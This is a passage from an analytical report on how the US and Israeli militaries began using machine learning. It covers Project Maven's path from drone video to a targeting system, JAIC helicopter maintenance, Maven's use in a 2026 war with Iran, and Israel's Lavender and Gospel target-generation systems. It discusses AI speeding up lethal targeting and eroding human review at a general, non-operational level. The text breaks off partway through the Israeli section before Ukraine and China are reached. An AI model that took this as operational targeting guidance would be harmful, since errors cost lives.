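# How the United States, Israel, Ukraine and China Began Using Military AI, and What Each Start Means for Oversight

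## What does it mean for a military to adopt AI "support-first"?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft memos, predict which aircraft part will fail next, find vehicles in drone video and steer missiles in the last seconds of flight. A common view, called the support-first claim, holds that militaries adopt AI for logistics, maintenance, training and administration before they adopt it for combat. The order matters for oversight because a military that spends its first years with AI on repair schedules can learn to test and supervise software while most mistakes waste money and time, whereas one that begins with lists of people to attack has to learn this when mistakes can kill people.

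Which military use of AI came first depends on what counts as AI. According to Madhavan and Sahu's *A Survey of Military AI Technologies* (2024), the US Air Force funded one of the earliest AI programs, the Logic Theorist, in 1956, and hand-written "if this, then that" rules have long been the backbone of missile guidance and autopilots. If such rules count as AI, weapons came first, decades ago. The current dispute is about machine learning, meaning software that derives its own rules from examples, and "AI" is used in that sense below. A country's entry route is the military function in which its forces first used such software regularly, together with the path by which it spread from there.

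### Seven functions, from the office to the strike

Administrative work is the military use of AI farthest from the use of force. In December 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, opened a chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, to its staff. Typical tasks include summarising policy documents and drafting contract papers, according to OpenAI's description of its own product in ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some early users liked the platform for memos, slides and award packages, while others doubted that it could do much more.

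Maintenance and logistics come next. In predictive maintenance, sensors record data such as engine temperatures, the loads on an airframe and the weather in flight. A model compares these readings with the manufacturer's specifications and past repair records to estimate when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it beforehand. The Washington Times (2022) described a simpler tool that searched the US Air Force's maintenance logs, including handwritten ones, and suggested the likely fault to a mechanic on a tablet.

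In training, AI can generate simulated battles and model how an enemy might behave, which gives crews something to practise against.

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) comes next. It involves collecting and interpreting information about an adversary. The standard example is object detection in drone video, which was the first task of Project Maven, a US programme that began in 2017. A model marks the vehicles or buildings in each frame so that analysts do not have to watch every hour of video themselves.

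A battle management system shows forces on a shared map and passes information and tasks between units. AI in these systems typically does fusion, which means combining data from different sensors to work out things such as whether a radar return and a drone image show the same vehicle. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes how allied forces tried a tool called ConductorOS that fused sensor data in this way at the 2025 Talisman Sabre exercise.

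Target nomination means proposing a person, object or place for attack before anyone approves the strike. Israel's Lavender system is the best-known case. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a database that gives each person a risk score based on phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address. The system ranks people by score and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action.

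Weapon guidance is the last function before impact. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile carries an algorithm, trained on more than 800,000 images, that can lock on to a fixed target without the operator. Wood and colleagues calculate that those images would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of video, and they ask whether that is enough training for a weapon likely to kill a vehicle's crew.

This order reflects only distance from the use of force. A bad forecast of equipment failure can still bring down an aircraft, and some logistics takes place under fire. For that reason, the annex to *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021), which covers a similar range of uses from autonomous weapons to record-keeping, separates resupply vehicles in combat from warehouses in the rear.

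### Decision support and autonomous weapons

How close software is to the use of force is also a poor guide to how much it does by itself. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) distinguishes between whether a system takes a direct part in lethal decisions and how much authority people hand over to it. Lavender is closely involved in lethal decisions, but formally it only recommends. That makes it a decision-support system, software that sorts, ranks or recommends while a person decides. The United States used such systems to speed up targeting in its war against Iran, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

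The most cited definition of an autonomous weapon, in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, is a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which quotes this definition, adds that there is no universally accepted test for a fully autonomous weapon and that most of the literature treats autonomy as a spectrum. Military writers divide that spectrum by the human's role. A person "in the loop" makes each decision, a person "on the loop" watches the machine act and can step in, and a person "out of the loop" does neither.

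The two kinds of system tend to go wrong in different ways. Wood and colleagues worry that target recommendations let people shed the moral burden of choosing who dies, and that the way a screen presents a recommendation can sway even an officer with full authority to refuse it. Their simpler concern about tightly limited autonomous weapons is whether they work and behave predictably.

The line between decision support and an autonomous weapon can blur in use. Kreps imagines two allied teams with the same intelligence feed, one of which fires at once on the system's recommendation while the other waits for human review. Both teams have decision-support software and no one has bought an autonomous weapon, but the team that fires at once has come close to operating one.

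### Where intelligence belongs

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the hard case for the support-first claim. Suppose an analyst's software draws a box round every lorry in six hours of drone footage. With the same model, the same screen and the same saving in labour, she may be counting cross-border traffic for a weekly report, which is office work, or passing one lorry's position to an armed aircraft, which makes the box the first step of a strike.

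Officials and analysts differ on whether intelligence work counts as support. In July 2024, Major Michael Kanaan, then a deputy chief information officer in the Pentagon's AI office, listed translation by intelligence analysts among routine tasks suited to AI, along with personnel templates and the scheduling of sorties, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. An essay in War on the Rocks also groups better intelligence with logistics and the "back office", as incremental modernisation. By contrast, *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, from the Wharton business school's Mack Institute, has a table that appears to list image analysis among "mission functions", with infantry and artillery. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 gives intelligence its own pillar, separate from warfighting and enterprise operations. Yet the Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration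 Strategy* includes a project to turn intelligence into weapons faster, which seems closer to warfighting than to office work.

There are decent reasons to classify intelligence processing and target nomination separately. Software that processes intelligence need not displace human judgment about a strike, whereas target nomination may. But Wood and colleagues also observe that both can produce the same error with the same severity. They use MetaConstellation, a platform from the US company Palantir, to show how one shades into the other. It merges satellite, radar and social-media data and, according to Palantir, alerts users when conditions they have set are met. Such a tool can contribute a great deal to a strike without being labelled "targeting".

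No definition of "support-first" will satisfy everyone, so this report gives two results for each of the four countries, one that counts intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) as non-support work and one that leaves ISR out. When ISR is counted, a military that first used AI to sort drone video did not begin with support work. When ISR is left out, a military was support-first if it used AI for administration, maintenance and logistics, or training before battle management, target nomination or weapon guidance. If the two results differ, the verdict on that country depends on whether ISR is counted.

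### Three strengths of the claim

Kanaan gave a practical argument for starting with support. He said AI would have its most profound effects in back-office functions, "at least in the short term", because these tasks are easier to start with and carry less risk. They don't require extensive training of the software or major changes to existing procedures.

Jon Lindsay and Avi Goldfarb have a theory of why a military might adopt AI for support work first, which Georgia Tech summarised in 2022. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and sound judgment more valuable. The mining company Rio Tinto can run driverless trucks because its routes are predictable and its data plentiful. In war, conditions are usually unpredictable and data is usually limited, so Lindsay advised looking for military AI in "personnel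 systems, administration, logistics, and repairs".

He extended the argument in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) with a case from the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile defence programme because, he argued, nobody could test its software under realistic conditions before it was needed. Programmers had flown out to Navy ships by helicopter to fix faulty code, but a nuclear exchange lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

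I find none of this enough to establish an order of adoption.

Lindsay and Goldfarb explain where AI should work well, but militaries often buy what they badly need before it works well. Kreps finds that in recent wars AI has moved from research to combat at unprecedented speed. Only dates can show whether a military adopted AI support-first, and which dates count depends on how strong a claim one makes.

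The strongest form of the claim covers every military, so one well-documented counterexample would refute it, such as a force that regularly used AI in targeting while its repair depots still used paper records.

A more careful version of the claim is that militaries at peace start with support functions by default, but war can change that order. The Carnegie Endowment gives this some backing. It expects a total war with a peer adversary to remove most barriers to military AI, though not all, through intensified research, streamlined reviews and broad support at every level of command. A wartime army that begins with drones is therefore consistent with this version. Several militaries that began with combat functions without facing a major war would refute it, but a single exception would only weaken it, since a default allows exceptions. "Peace" also needs to be defined in advance, because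 a state may bomb insurgents abroad for years while its own territory is quiet. Without a fixed definition, a defender of the claim could reclassify every awkward case as war.

The weakest version of the support-first claim is that some militaries choose to start with support. A US centre that began with maintenance is an obvious candidate. Evidence of that choice has to include a plan or budget that prioritised support work before anyone knew which projects would succeed. If the same military paid for targeting software at the same time and just finished the maintenance tool sooner, it did not choose support-first. A critic would have to show this for every apparent case to refute the claim altogether.

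### Four meanings of "first"

Even with the functions sorted and the claim pinned down, "first" can refer to four different events.

| "First" means | What settles it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| First announced | A dated speech, strategy or press release | The work may have begun years earlier, or may never deliver |
| First funded | A contract or budget line | AI bought as part of a missile or aircraft may have no line of its own |
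| First fielded | Ordinary units using the system in their regular work | A trial in an exercise can look like fielding |
| First used at scale | Counts of users, units or tasks | Different counts favour different functions |

Fielding comes closest to what "entry route" means because it requires regular use, but it is hard to observe. Kreps describes "shadow" adoption, in which units bring in commercial tools without a formal purchase, so there is no announcement or contract. She also warns that success in exercises may overstate how ready a tool is for battle.

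For the United States, the answer depends on whether "first" refers to fielding date or scale. Maven, which analyzes drone video, went from training its algorithm to live operations in under a year, long before the office chatbot GenAI.mil existed. But the chatbot ranks first if scale is measured by number of users. The Pentagon's AI users rose from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in the year to May 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). By September, GenAI.mil alone had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), although a report published a day earlier counted only about half a million heavier users (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A video tool with a few hundred analysts may still shape far more strikes than a chatbot with two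 million users.

Secrecy distorts all four tests. Wood and colleagues concede that much about military systems is classified, that they favoured examples with more public information, and that they had to extrapolate for the rest. The Pentagon publicises its chatbot's user numbers, but Wood and colleagues could establish little beyond the purpose of Titan, a Palantir truck that the US Army has received for AI-assisted targeting. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

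Public evidence about military AI favours the uses a state wants to advertise, which vary by state. A government that wants to look responsible will talk about maintenance and paperwork, while one that wants to deter an enemy or sell drones will talk about weapons. Testimony or a contract notice that conflicts with the official account deserves more weight than a launch event, and official silence about early targeting work is poor evidence that there was none.

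## Did the United States start with support work?

By early 2019, American intelligence analysts had spent a year using machine learning on drone video from the war against the Islamic State group (ISIS). They did this under Project Maven, which has since grown into the system that US forces used to find and strike targets in Iran in 2026. The United States is the usual example for the claim that militaries first used AI for support work, largely because of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon created in June 2018 to spread AI across the armed forces. The JAIC's first two projects, in early 2019, dealt with helicopter repairs and wildfires.

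### Two beginnings

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work established Project Maven on 26 April 2017 in the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He directed the new team to automate part of the analysis of drone video "in support of the Defeat-ISIS campaign". He wanted algorithms that could detect and classify objects and alert an analyst, and he told the team to add them to existing systems in 90-day rounds. The team's wider objective was to turn the department's data into "actionable intelligence". The undersecretary for intelligence oversaw the team.

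Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people labelled more than 150,000 images by hand to train the software. Drone analysts then tried early versions, and the developers made changes when the analysts found faults. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team day to day, said the immediate focus was on 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* (2017). He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. In early December 2017, just over six months after the project started, the first algorithms went to analysts supporting real drone missions against ISIS. Allen put the cost at about $70 million.

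Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan wrote the JAIC's founding memo, which followed on 27 June 2018. Elsewhere in this section, "Shanahan" refers to Jack Shanahan, the air force general who directed Maven and then the JAIC. The memo, reproduced in Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018), specified that Project Maven would be the centre's first "National Mission Initiative", a large project shared by several services, so on paper the JAIC also began with drone video.

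In JAIC's *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan Media Briefing on AI-Related Initiatives* (2019), Shanahan recalled that in 2018 the centre had a handful of people, no money and no permanent offices, and that most of its 2019 funding arrived only in March. In *AMCOM G-3 partners with JAIC* (Parrish, 2021), an Army official said the predictive maintenance work began in January 2019. Disaster relief work followed in February, according to RallyPoint's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC)*, which reproduces the centre's description of itself.

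Maven's relationship to the JAIC was ambiguous. When Shanahan presented the two new projects to reporters in February 2019, he described Maven as the intelligence undersecretary's initiative and said the JAIC stayed closely integrated with it (Federal News Network, *DoD rips wrapping paper off of new Joint AI Center*, 2019). A month later, his Senate testimony, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Shanahan, 2019), listed Maven's work among the JAIC's own early initiatives, along with maintenance, disaster relief and cyber defence.

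| "First" means | Drone video (Maven) | Repairs and disaster relief (JAIC) |
|---|---|---|
| First announced | Memo of April 2017 | Centre created in June 2018; both projects presented in February 2019 |
| First funded | Mid-2017, about $70 million | Most 2019 money arrived in March 2019; the centre's whole budget was under $90 million |
| First fielded | December 2017 | First helicopter model delivered in March 2019 |
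| First used at scale | Successor system had more than 20,000 users by May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026 | No count of users; more than 400,000 repair entries corrected |

Maven comes first on the first three tests, and it was fielded about 15 months earlier. The fourth test is weak evidence because it compares analysts with repair entries. The user figures come from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by CSIS, a Washington think tank, and from Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

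These dates show that Maven preceded the JAIC's maintenance work, but not that it preceded all American maintenance software that learned from data. Allen claimed only that Maven was the Pentagon's first attempt to use deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind modern image recognition, at a commercial standard in a combat theatre. Shanahan said in February 2019 that there were many predictive maintenance efforts across the services and that the JAIC was still finding out who was doing what. In March he mentioned "promising results" from another Pentagon office, the Defense Innovation Unit, on other Army and Air Force vehicles and aircraft. He gave no dates for any of these efforts. If one was in regular use before December 2017, maintenance came first.

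### Why the JAIC chose repairs and wildfires

Shanahan told a panel at the US Naval Academy, "We start with low-consequence use cases for a reason." The quote is from a Defense Department news story that Conservative Daily News reposted without its original date as *DOD Focuses Early AI Use on 'Low Consequence' Applications*. He said results are easier to assess in narrow applications. Every combatant command (the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport) wanted AI to help with decisions, such as by writing an operational plan in two weeks instead of two years. But Shanahan said nobody had yet proven that the rewards in such "mission-critical" work justified the risks.

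Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019), which reports on his remarks that September, describes the same policy: the JAIC was "very deliberately" starting with low-risk, non-lethal projects and would move on to intelligence analysis and targeting the following year.

In his Senate testimony of March 2019, Shanahan gave different reasons. He said the centre had chosen its early initiatives to have an effect quickly, prove that its way of working was sound, learn fast and build reusable tools. He did not mention low risk. The H-60 (Black Hawk) helicopter suited these aims because there was enough data to train algorithms, criteria for return on investment could be defined, and the defence secretary had told the services to get more aircraft ready to fly. Federal News Network adds that Special Operations Command already had usable data from its helicopters.

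Both explanations may be true. An organisation that starts with repairs out of caution will keep AI away from targeting until it has evidence that the software is reliable, but one that starts there because the data is good will move to targeting as soon as the targeting data is good too. The second explanation is close to the theory of Lindsay and Goldfarb, who expect AI to work best where data is plentiful and conditions are predictable. Data quality is a weaker safeguard than caution, because an organisation that uses it to decide where to apply AI need not consider what happens when the software is wrong.

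Shanahan described another advantage of disaster relief in the February briefing, calling it an "open" mission for which outsiders would be "spring-loaded to work with the DoD", whereas on some other projects "they might have some concerns".

Maven turned to Google for software to search its drone footage, and thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's involvement, according to The Nation (2026). They objected that the military could use Google's video analysis to target lethal strikes. Work, who had founded Maven, replied that the analysis could also save lives, by killing terrorists before they attacked or by preventing strikes that might harm bystanders. Google nevertheless decided in 2018 to withdraw. Its initial contract was worth $9 million, but according to Breaking Defense the company had projected that this would grow to $15 million and ultimately to $250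 million.

It is reasonable to infer that the JAIC picked disaster relief partly to win back engineers and companies. But Shanahan did not name Google in his remark about "concerns", and he also said that state and federal agencies urgently needed help after the recent California fires. Technology companies were also wary of national security work before the petition. In 2017, Allen attributed this to the Snowden leaks and the election of Donald Trump.

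The protest did not stop Maven's drone video work. According to CSIS, Palantir, a data analytics company, replaced Google shortly after it left and has remained the main industrial partner. Outside pressure may, however, have influenced which project the Pentagon presented as its introduction to military AI.

The disaster work also built on earlier military technology. Shanahan told Adam Stone of the trade publication C4ISRNET that it was "a logical extension of Project Maven", whose software picked out vehicles in aerial video. The JAIC's team used the same family of techniques to plot the edge of a wildfire so that commanders and firefighters could see where the flames had reached. The team started with video and planned to add still images. The centre later delivered early versions of tools for mapping fire perimeters and assessing damage.

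### How the helicopter work ran

The maintenance project began with an engine fault in the H-60 helicopter. Shanahan told Stone that when an H-60 flies in the deserts of the Middle East, sand can melt inside the engine, with possibly catastrophic results. The 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, which flies helicopters for special operations forces, already had a plan to analyse data from its H-60 fleet. The JAIC joined to see whether an algorithm could detect the signs of this failure and predict when it would happen. The project later grew to 12 lines of work.

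The data came from sensors that record how the aircraft is running and from mechanics' maintenance forms and part records. Chris Shumeyko, a product manager at the JAIC, told Parrish that experts would ordinarily read through all this to spot trends, but that they were liable to miss warning signs as the volume grew.

The written records contained errors. After a repair, a mechanic describes the job in ordinary words and also enters a work unit code, a string of letters and numbers that stands for a type of component. If she replaces a fuel pump but enters the code for a gearbox, the description is right, but software that counts failures by code will record a gearbox failure and miss the pump failure. A model trained on records with enough of these errors will learn a false history of the fleet's failures.

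To deal with this, the centre and the regiment built a tool called the Work Unit Code Corrector. It reads the mechanic's free text and works out which code fits. It can then correct old records or suggest a code while the mechanic fills in the form. The JAIC reported that the tool had corrected more than 400,000 historical entries, and that the regiment had used its own funds to adapt it for two other types of helicopter.

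A second tool, AutoFire, dealt with engines that had already failed. Maintainers sometimes send these engines to an Army depot in Corpus Christi, Texas, where staff take them apart and write a report on each component. For example, a crew might notice low torque, and the inspection might trace it to a stray object that damaged the engine. AutoFire analyses these reports to find the primary cause of the failure, which a board of people used to do. When Parrish wrote about it in 2021, the Army was still describing the time savings as a future benefit.

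The prediction came from an engine health model, which the centre delivered to Special Operations Command. JAIC's *A Timeline of Transformation* dates the delivery to 2019, and the model is probably the "first model" that Shanahan said had gone out that March.

In February 2019 Shanahan said the regiment's data was "pretty good and ready to train an algorithm against". Yet the JAIC later built a tool that changed hundreds of thousands of entries, and Shumeyko said "dirty data" had held the maintenance community back for years. These accounts do not conflict if the first engine model relied only on sensor readings, but if it also learned from the repair records, many of those records were wrong.

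There is no published comparison of aircraft availability before and after the tools were introduced, so it is unclear whether they made more helicopters ready to fly. The JAIC set out to increase readiness, reduce unscheduled maintenance and lower costs, according to its profile of the project's deputy director. A maintenance official in Army special operations aviation said that the tools had arrived three to five years sooner than they otherwise would have and had already had "a significant impact on our mission". But neither he nor the centre gave a readiness figure to support this, and Parrish's account doesn't include one. There is also no published count of engines that mechanics replaced in time, or rate of false alarms. The software made 400,000 corrections, but that total doesn't show how many were right.

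This is awkward for the case Shanahan made at the Naval Academy, where he defended narrow uses because their results are easy to assess. In the Senate, he promised defined criteria for the return on investment, but people outside the Pentagon still cannot tell whether the project met them. Errors in the corrector would also have mattered to some mechanics, because the Army used the corrected records to judge their experience and skill when it planned assignments and assessed performance.

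### From repairs to "maneuver and fires"

The JAIC never intended to work only on repairs. In the same briefing at which he introduced the first two projects, Shanahan said the centre was exploring work for fiscal 2020 on command and control against rivals of similar strength. On 30 August 2019, he told reporters that the biggest project of fiscal 2020, which began that October, would be "AI for maneuver and fires", meaning moving forces and firing weapons. It included target development, autonomous and swarming systems, and shortening the time between a sensor detecting a target and a weapon attacking it. If the JAIC had a support-first phase, it lasted about nine months.

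In May 2020 the JAIC hired Booz Allen Hamilton to help develop AI for joint warfighting. Two years later the Pentagon merged the JAIC and several other technology groups into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to an article on a George Washington University site.

Around 2022 the Pentagon split the Maven programme. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, took over the computer vision, while the new AI office paid for licences for Maven Smart System, a Palantir product. Strictly, "Maven" is the government programme, and Maven Smart System is the software most of its users see.

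The software began by identifying objects and now covers most of the steps that lead to a strike. CSIS and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, have described the sequence:

1. The system gathers data from many sources onto one map. The US command for the Middle East was drawing on 179 of them in 2024.
2. Computer vision models search satellite and drone imagery and put a yellow box round each possible target.
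3. A person checks the label and, with a few clicks, moves the detection into a targeting workflow.
4. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same screen.

Stanley said that people used to do this across eight or nine separate systems, carrying the detections from one to the next by hand. The best evidence of the labour saved comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran in 2023 and 2024. An assessment cited by CSIS found that a cell of roughly 20 people using the system matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. Kreps's warning about exercises applies to this comparison.

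In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for the system, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

In a memo dated 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven Smart System a "program of record" by the end of September. This status gives a project its own stable place in the defence budget. (The wider Maven programme received it in 2023, according to Palantir, quoted in DefenseScoop (2026).) The order came nearly nine years after Maven began and less than two weeks into a war in which the military was already relying on it. Feinberg wrote that the step would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and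 clear lines of accountability, but he allowed the deadlines to slip if meeting them would disrupt the system's users. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the memo in detail. The memo doesn't show whether officials carried out the order.

On 1 October 2026, a new licence opened Maven to every Marine Corps unit, including the reserves. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 5,500 Marines had used it in one month that summer.

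### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and used Maven Smart System from the first day. CSIS writes that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Terrill, defence officials credit it with more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives a figure of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

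The three figures are compatible. They imply a very heavy first day and an average of roughly 340 targets a day over the whole period, but they don't show how much of this was due to AI. An official of the geospatial agency has said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, a language model from Anthropic, raised it to 5,000. This is an estimate of capacity from one unnamed official, whose agency ran part of the programme. Since forces struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day, something other than processing speed must have determined the pace of strikes for most of the campaign.

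Shanahan, now retired, is cautious about the system that grew out of his project. At a panel recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, he said that object detection from Maven's early days is still at the system's core. He thought it was "a fair question" how much of the rest is AI and how much is ordinary software for combining data. He doubted the value of boasting about 1,000 targets a day when ten well-chosen ones might achieve more. Steckler is also unimpressed by the totals and writes that faster and larger strikes have not brought strategic success.

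Shanahan would also have preferred a period of experiment before commercial language models were used anywhere near combat, and he was not convinced that the Pentagon had first evaluated them independently. The JAIC spent its first year on "low-consequence" work with repairs and wildfires, but as far as he could tell, the language models in Maven had no similar trial period.

Current policy favours speed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" fighting force "across all components, from front to back". One of its projects, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology developers to test new ways of fighting with AI, according to Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”*. The strategy also gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services, which contributed to a dispute with Anthropic. Defense One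 (2026) notes that this wording holds AI only to the legal standard that governs any use of force, but that the strategy does not explicitly drop the department's older preference for meaningful human control. The directive on autonomous weapons also remains in force.

Office AI is growing under the same strategy. The chatbot platform GenAI.mil now offers models from OpenAI and xAI alongside Google's Gemini, and it has about twenty times as many weekly users as Maven. But it opened eight years after analysts in the war against ISIS received Maven's algorithms.

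Maven has been spreading in the opposite direction from what the support-first claim predicts. It was built to interpret drone footage and became a targeting system, and clerks and supply officers are now taking it up. In September 2026 Stanley said the military was finding new uses for it in logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting, as reported in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). He added that the war with Iran had shown the need for a better view of the munitions stockpile. He also told a conference that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems the military used to analyse data, according to Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Marines now file their routine situation reports through it.

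### How far the American case fits

If intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) counts as non-support work, the United States did not start with support work. Maven was in use over a war zone in December 2017, while the earliest maintenance model with a known date is from March 2019.

A defender of the claim could reply that Maven was itself a cautious, support-like choice, and Allen's account lends this some support. Experts had advised the Pentagon to look for a narrow problem with plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Allen writes that officials picked drone video partly to avoid the harder ethical questions. Much of the work was counting cars and typing the totals into a spreadsheet, and Cukor said in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". But Allen also saw that the same footage could help decide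 whether a person was taking part in hostilities and was therefore open to attack. Although the stakes of a single count were usually low, the counts were still intelligence for an armed campaign, and moving from counting to targeting required no new source of data.

If ISR is left out, the answer changes, and the United States did start with support work. The helicopter model of March 2019 and the fire maps that followed came before any dated American use of machine learning for battle management or target nomination covered in this report. The clearest early evidence of Maven as a targeting tool comes from the 18th Airborne Corps exercises of 2023 and 2024. This result is less secure than the first because the military has not published when analysts first passed one of Maven's detections to a strike team, which could have been in Maven's first weeks.

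The JAIC started with support work, but the US armed forces as a whole did not, so they don't fit even the weakest version of the claim, that some militaries choose to begin with support. The JAIC's director planned to take up repairs and disasters before warfighting, and he carried out that plan. But the Defense Department, which paid for the JAIC, was funding Maven throughout and had named it as the JAIC's first initiative.

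The American case also shows that a military can begin learning to supervise AI in wartime, before it uses AI to schedule repairs. Shanahan told the Senate that Maven had "directly informed" the approach of the JAIC, and that Maven had produced the first templates for buying AI, testing it and assessing it in operations. The people who worked on helicopter engines were using methods the Pentagon had first tried in the war against ISIS.

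## Why did Israel's military AI begin in intelligence and targeting?

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF), like the Pentagon, first used machine learning to analyze intelligence. The Pentagon's Project Maven started with drone video, while the IDF started with phone calls and messages that Unit 8200, its signals intelligence branch, had been intercepting for years. Unit 8200 had collected far more of these than its analysts could review. The IDF also had a pressing use for the results, because its air force had run out of targets in earlier campaigns in Gaza.

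### Too many intercepts and too few targets

The Washington Post published a detailed history of this effort in December 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted. The Post's reporters interviewed more than a dozen people, many of them anonymously. In Israel it is a crime to describe military technology without the government's approval. The Post's account begins with the 2006 war against Hezbollah in Lebanon, when intelligence units typically did not share information with soldiers in the field. Unit 8200 and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, responded by building a single database for all military intelligence, which soldiers call "the pool".

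By about 2013 the unit was experimenting with data science. Its engineers tried off-the-shelf tools that could translate and analyse Arabic and Persian. Its leaders considered hiring Palantir, later Maven's main contractor, but decided to write their own software. The early tools could not distinguish coded conversations from ordinary ones. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, for example, and the software could not tell whether a conversation was about bombs or fruit.

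Unit 8200 also kept a "target bank", a standing list of Hamas and Hezbollah sites and people, with coordinates precise enough to identify one floor of an apartment building. Before a target entered the bank, analysts had to confirm it with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to approve it. Analysts also had to keep each entry up to date.

In wartime the air force used up targets faster than analysts could add them. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. Sources who had served in earlier operations said that three weeks of attacks in 2014, at 100 to 200 targets a day, left the air force with no targets of military value. Israel's commanders took this to mean that they needed more targets, rather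 than that bombing had achieved what it could.

Plentiful data is one of Lindsay and Goldfarb's conditions for useful AI. Militaries normally find it in offices and repair shops, but the IDF had it in intelligence because Israel had watched Gaza for decades. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the London defence think tank RUSI, writes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024) that Israel's intelligence network there is one of the densest in any modern conflict zone.

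### A directorate and a book

The IDF set up a targeting directorate inside Military Intelligence to produce targets faster with AI. Lappin's *IDF Now Identifies "as Many Targets in a Month as It Did in a Year"* dates its creation to 2019. In a June 2023 interview, Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff from 2019 to early 2023, dated it about a year later and described the directorate as a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers "powered by AI capabilities". Kochavi recalled that at a series of workshops around 2019, a senior general told him, "Enough already, artificial intelligence doesn't win wars."

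Yossi Sariel made the best-known argument for the new approach in *The Human-Machine Team*, a book he wrote during a 2019 sabbatical at the National Defense University in Washington and published under a pen name in 2021. He argued that armies could use digital traces to build target banks with the names, locations and behaviour of thousands of suspects. He thought AI would be especially useful in wartime, when it could "blast open" the "human bottleneck". He also predicted that within five years it could replace 80% of the intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages.

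The directorate already existed when the book came out, and Unit 8200 had been working with data science for more than seven years, so the book did not start the programme. But its author, Sariel, was in a position to act on it, because Kochavi chose him in the summer of 2020 to run Unit 8200. Sariel took command in February 2021 and divided intelligence work into what commanders called "AI factories", which produced hundreds of specialised algorithms. According to the NZ Herald article, the unit cut its Arabic specialists and removed several leaders who seemed resistant to AI. By October 2023, 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier.

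Two former senior commanders told the reporters that this emphasis on AI was a significant reason Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023. Junior analysts had once been able to take a warning directly to the unit's leaders. Under the new arrangement, the commanders said, an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border could not get a meeting with those leaders in time. Both commanders may have preferred the old organisation anyway, and an army can ignore a warning for reasons unrelated to software. Still, a unit that judges its work by the targets it produces has less reason to ask whether the enemy is about to attack.

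### From a field to a set of coordinates

Unit 8200 developed Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), the system at the centre of this work. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reports that one of Gospel's earliest public mentions was an innovation award in 2020. Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University who has worked for the government on targeting, told Brumfiel that Gospel "imitates what a group of intelligence officers used to do". The IDF has not published the system's design, but former officers and outside analysts have described enough of it to trace a target through the process.

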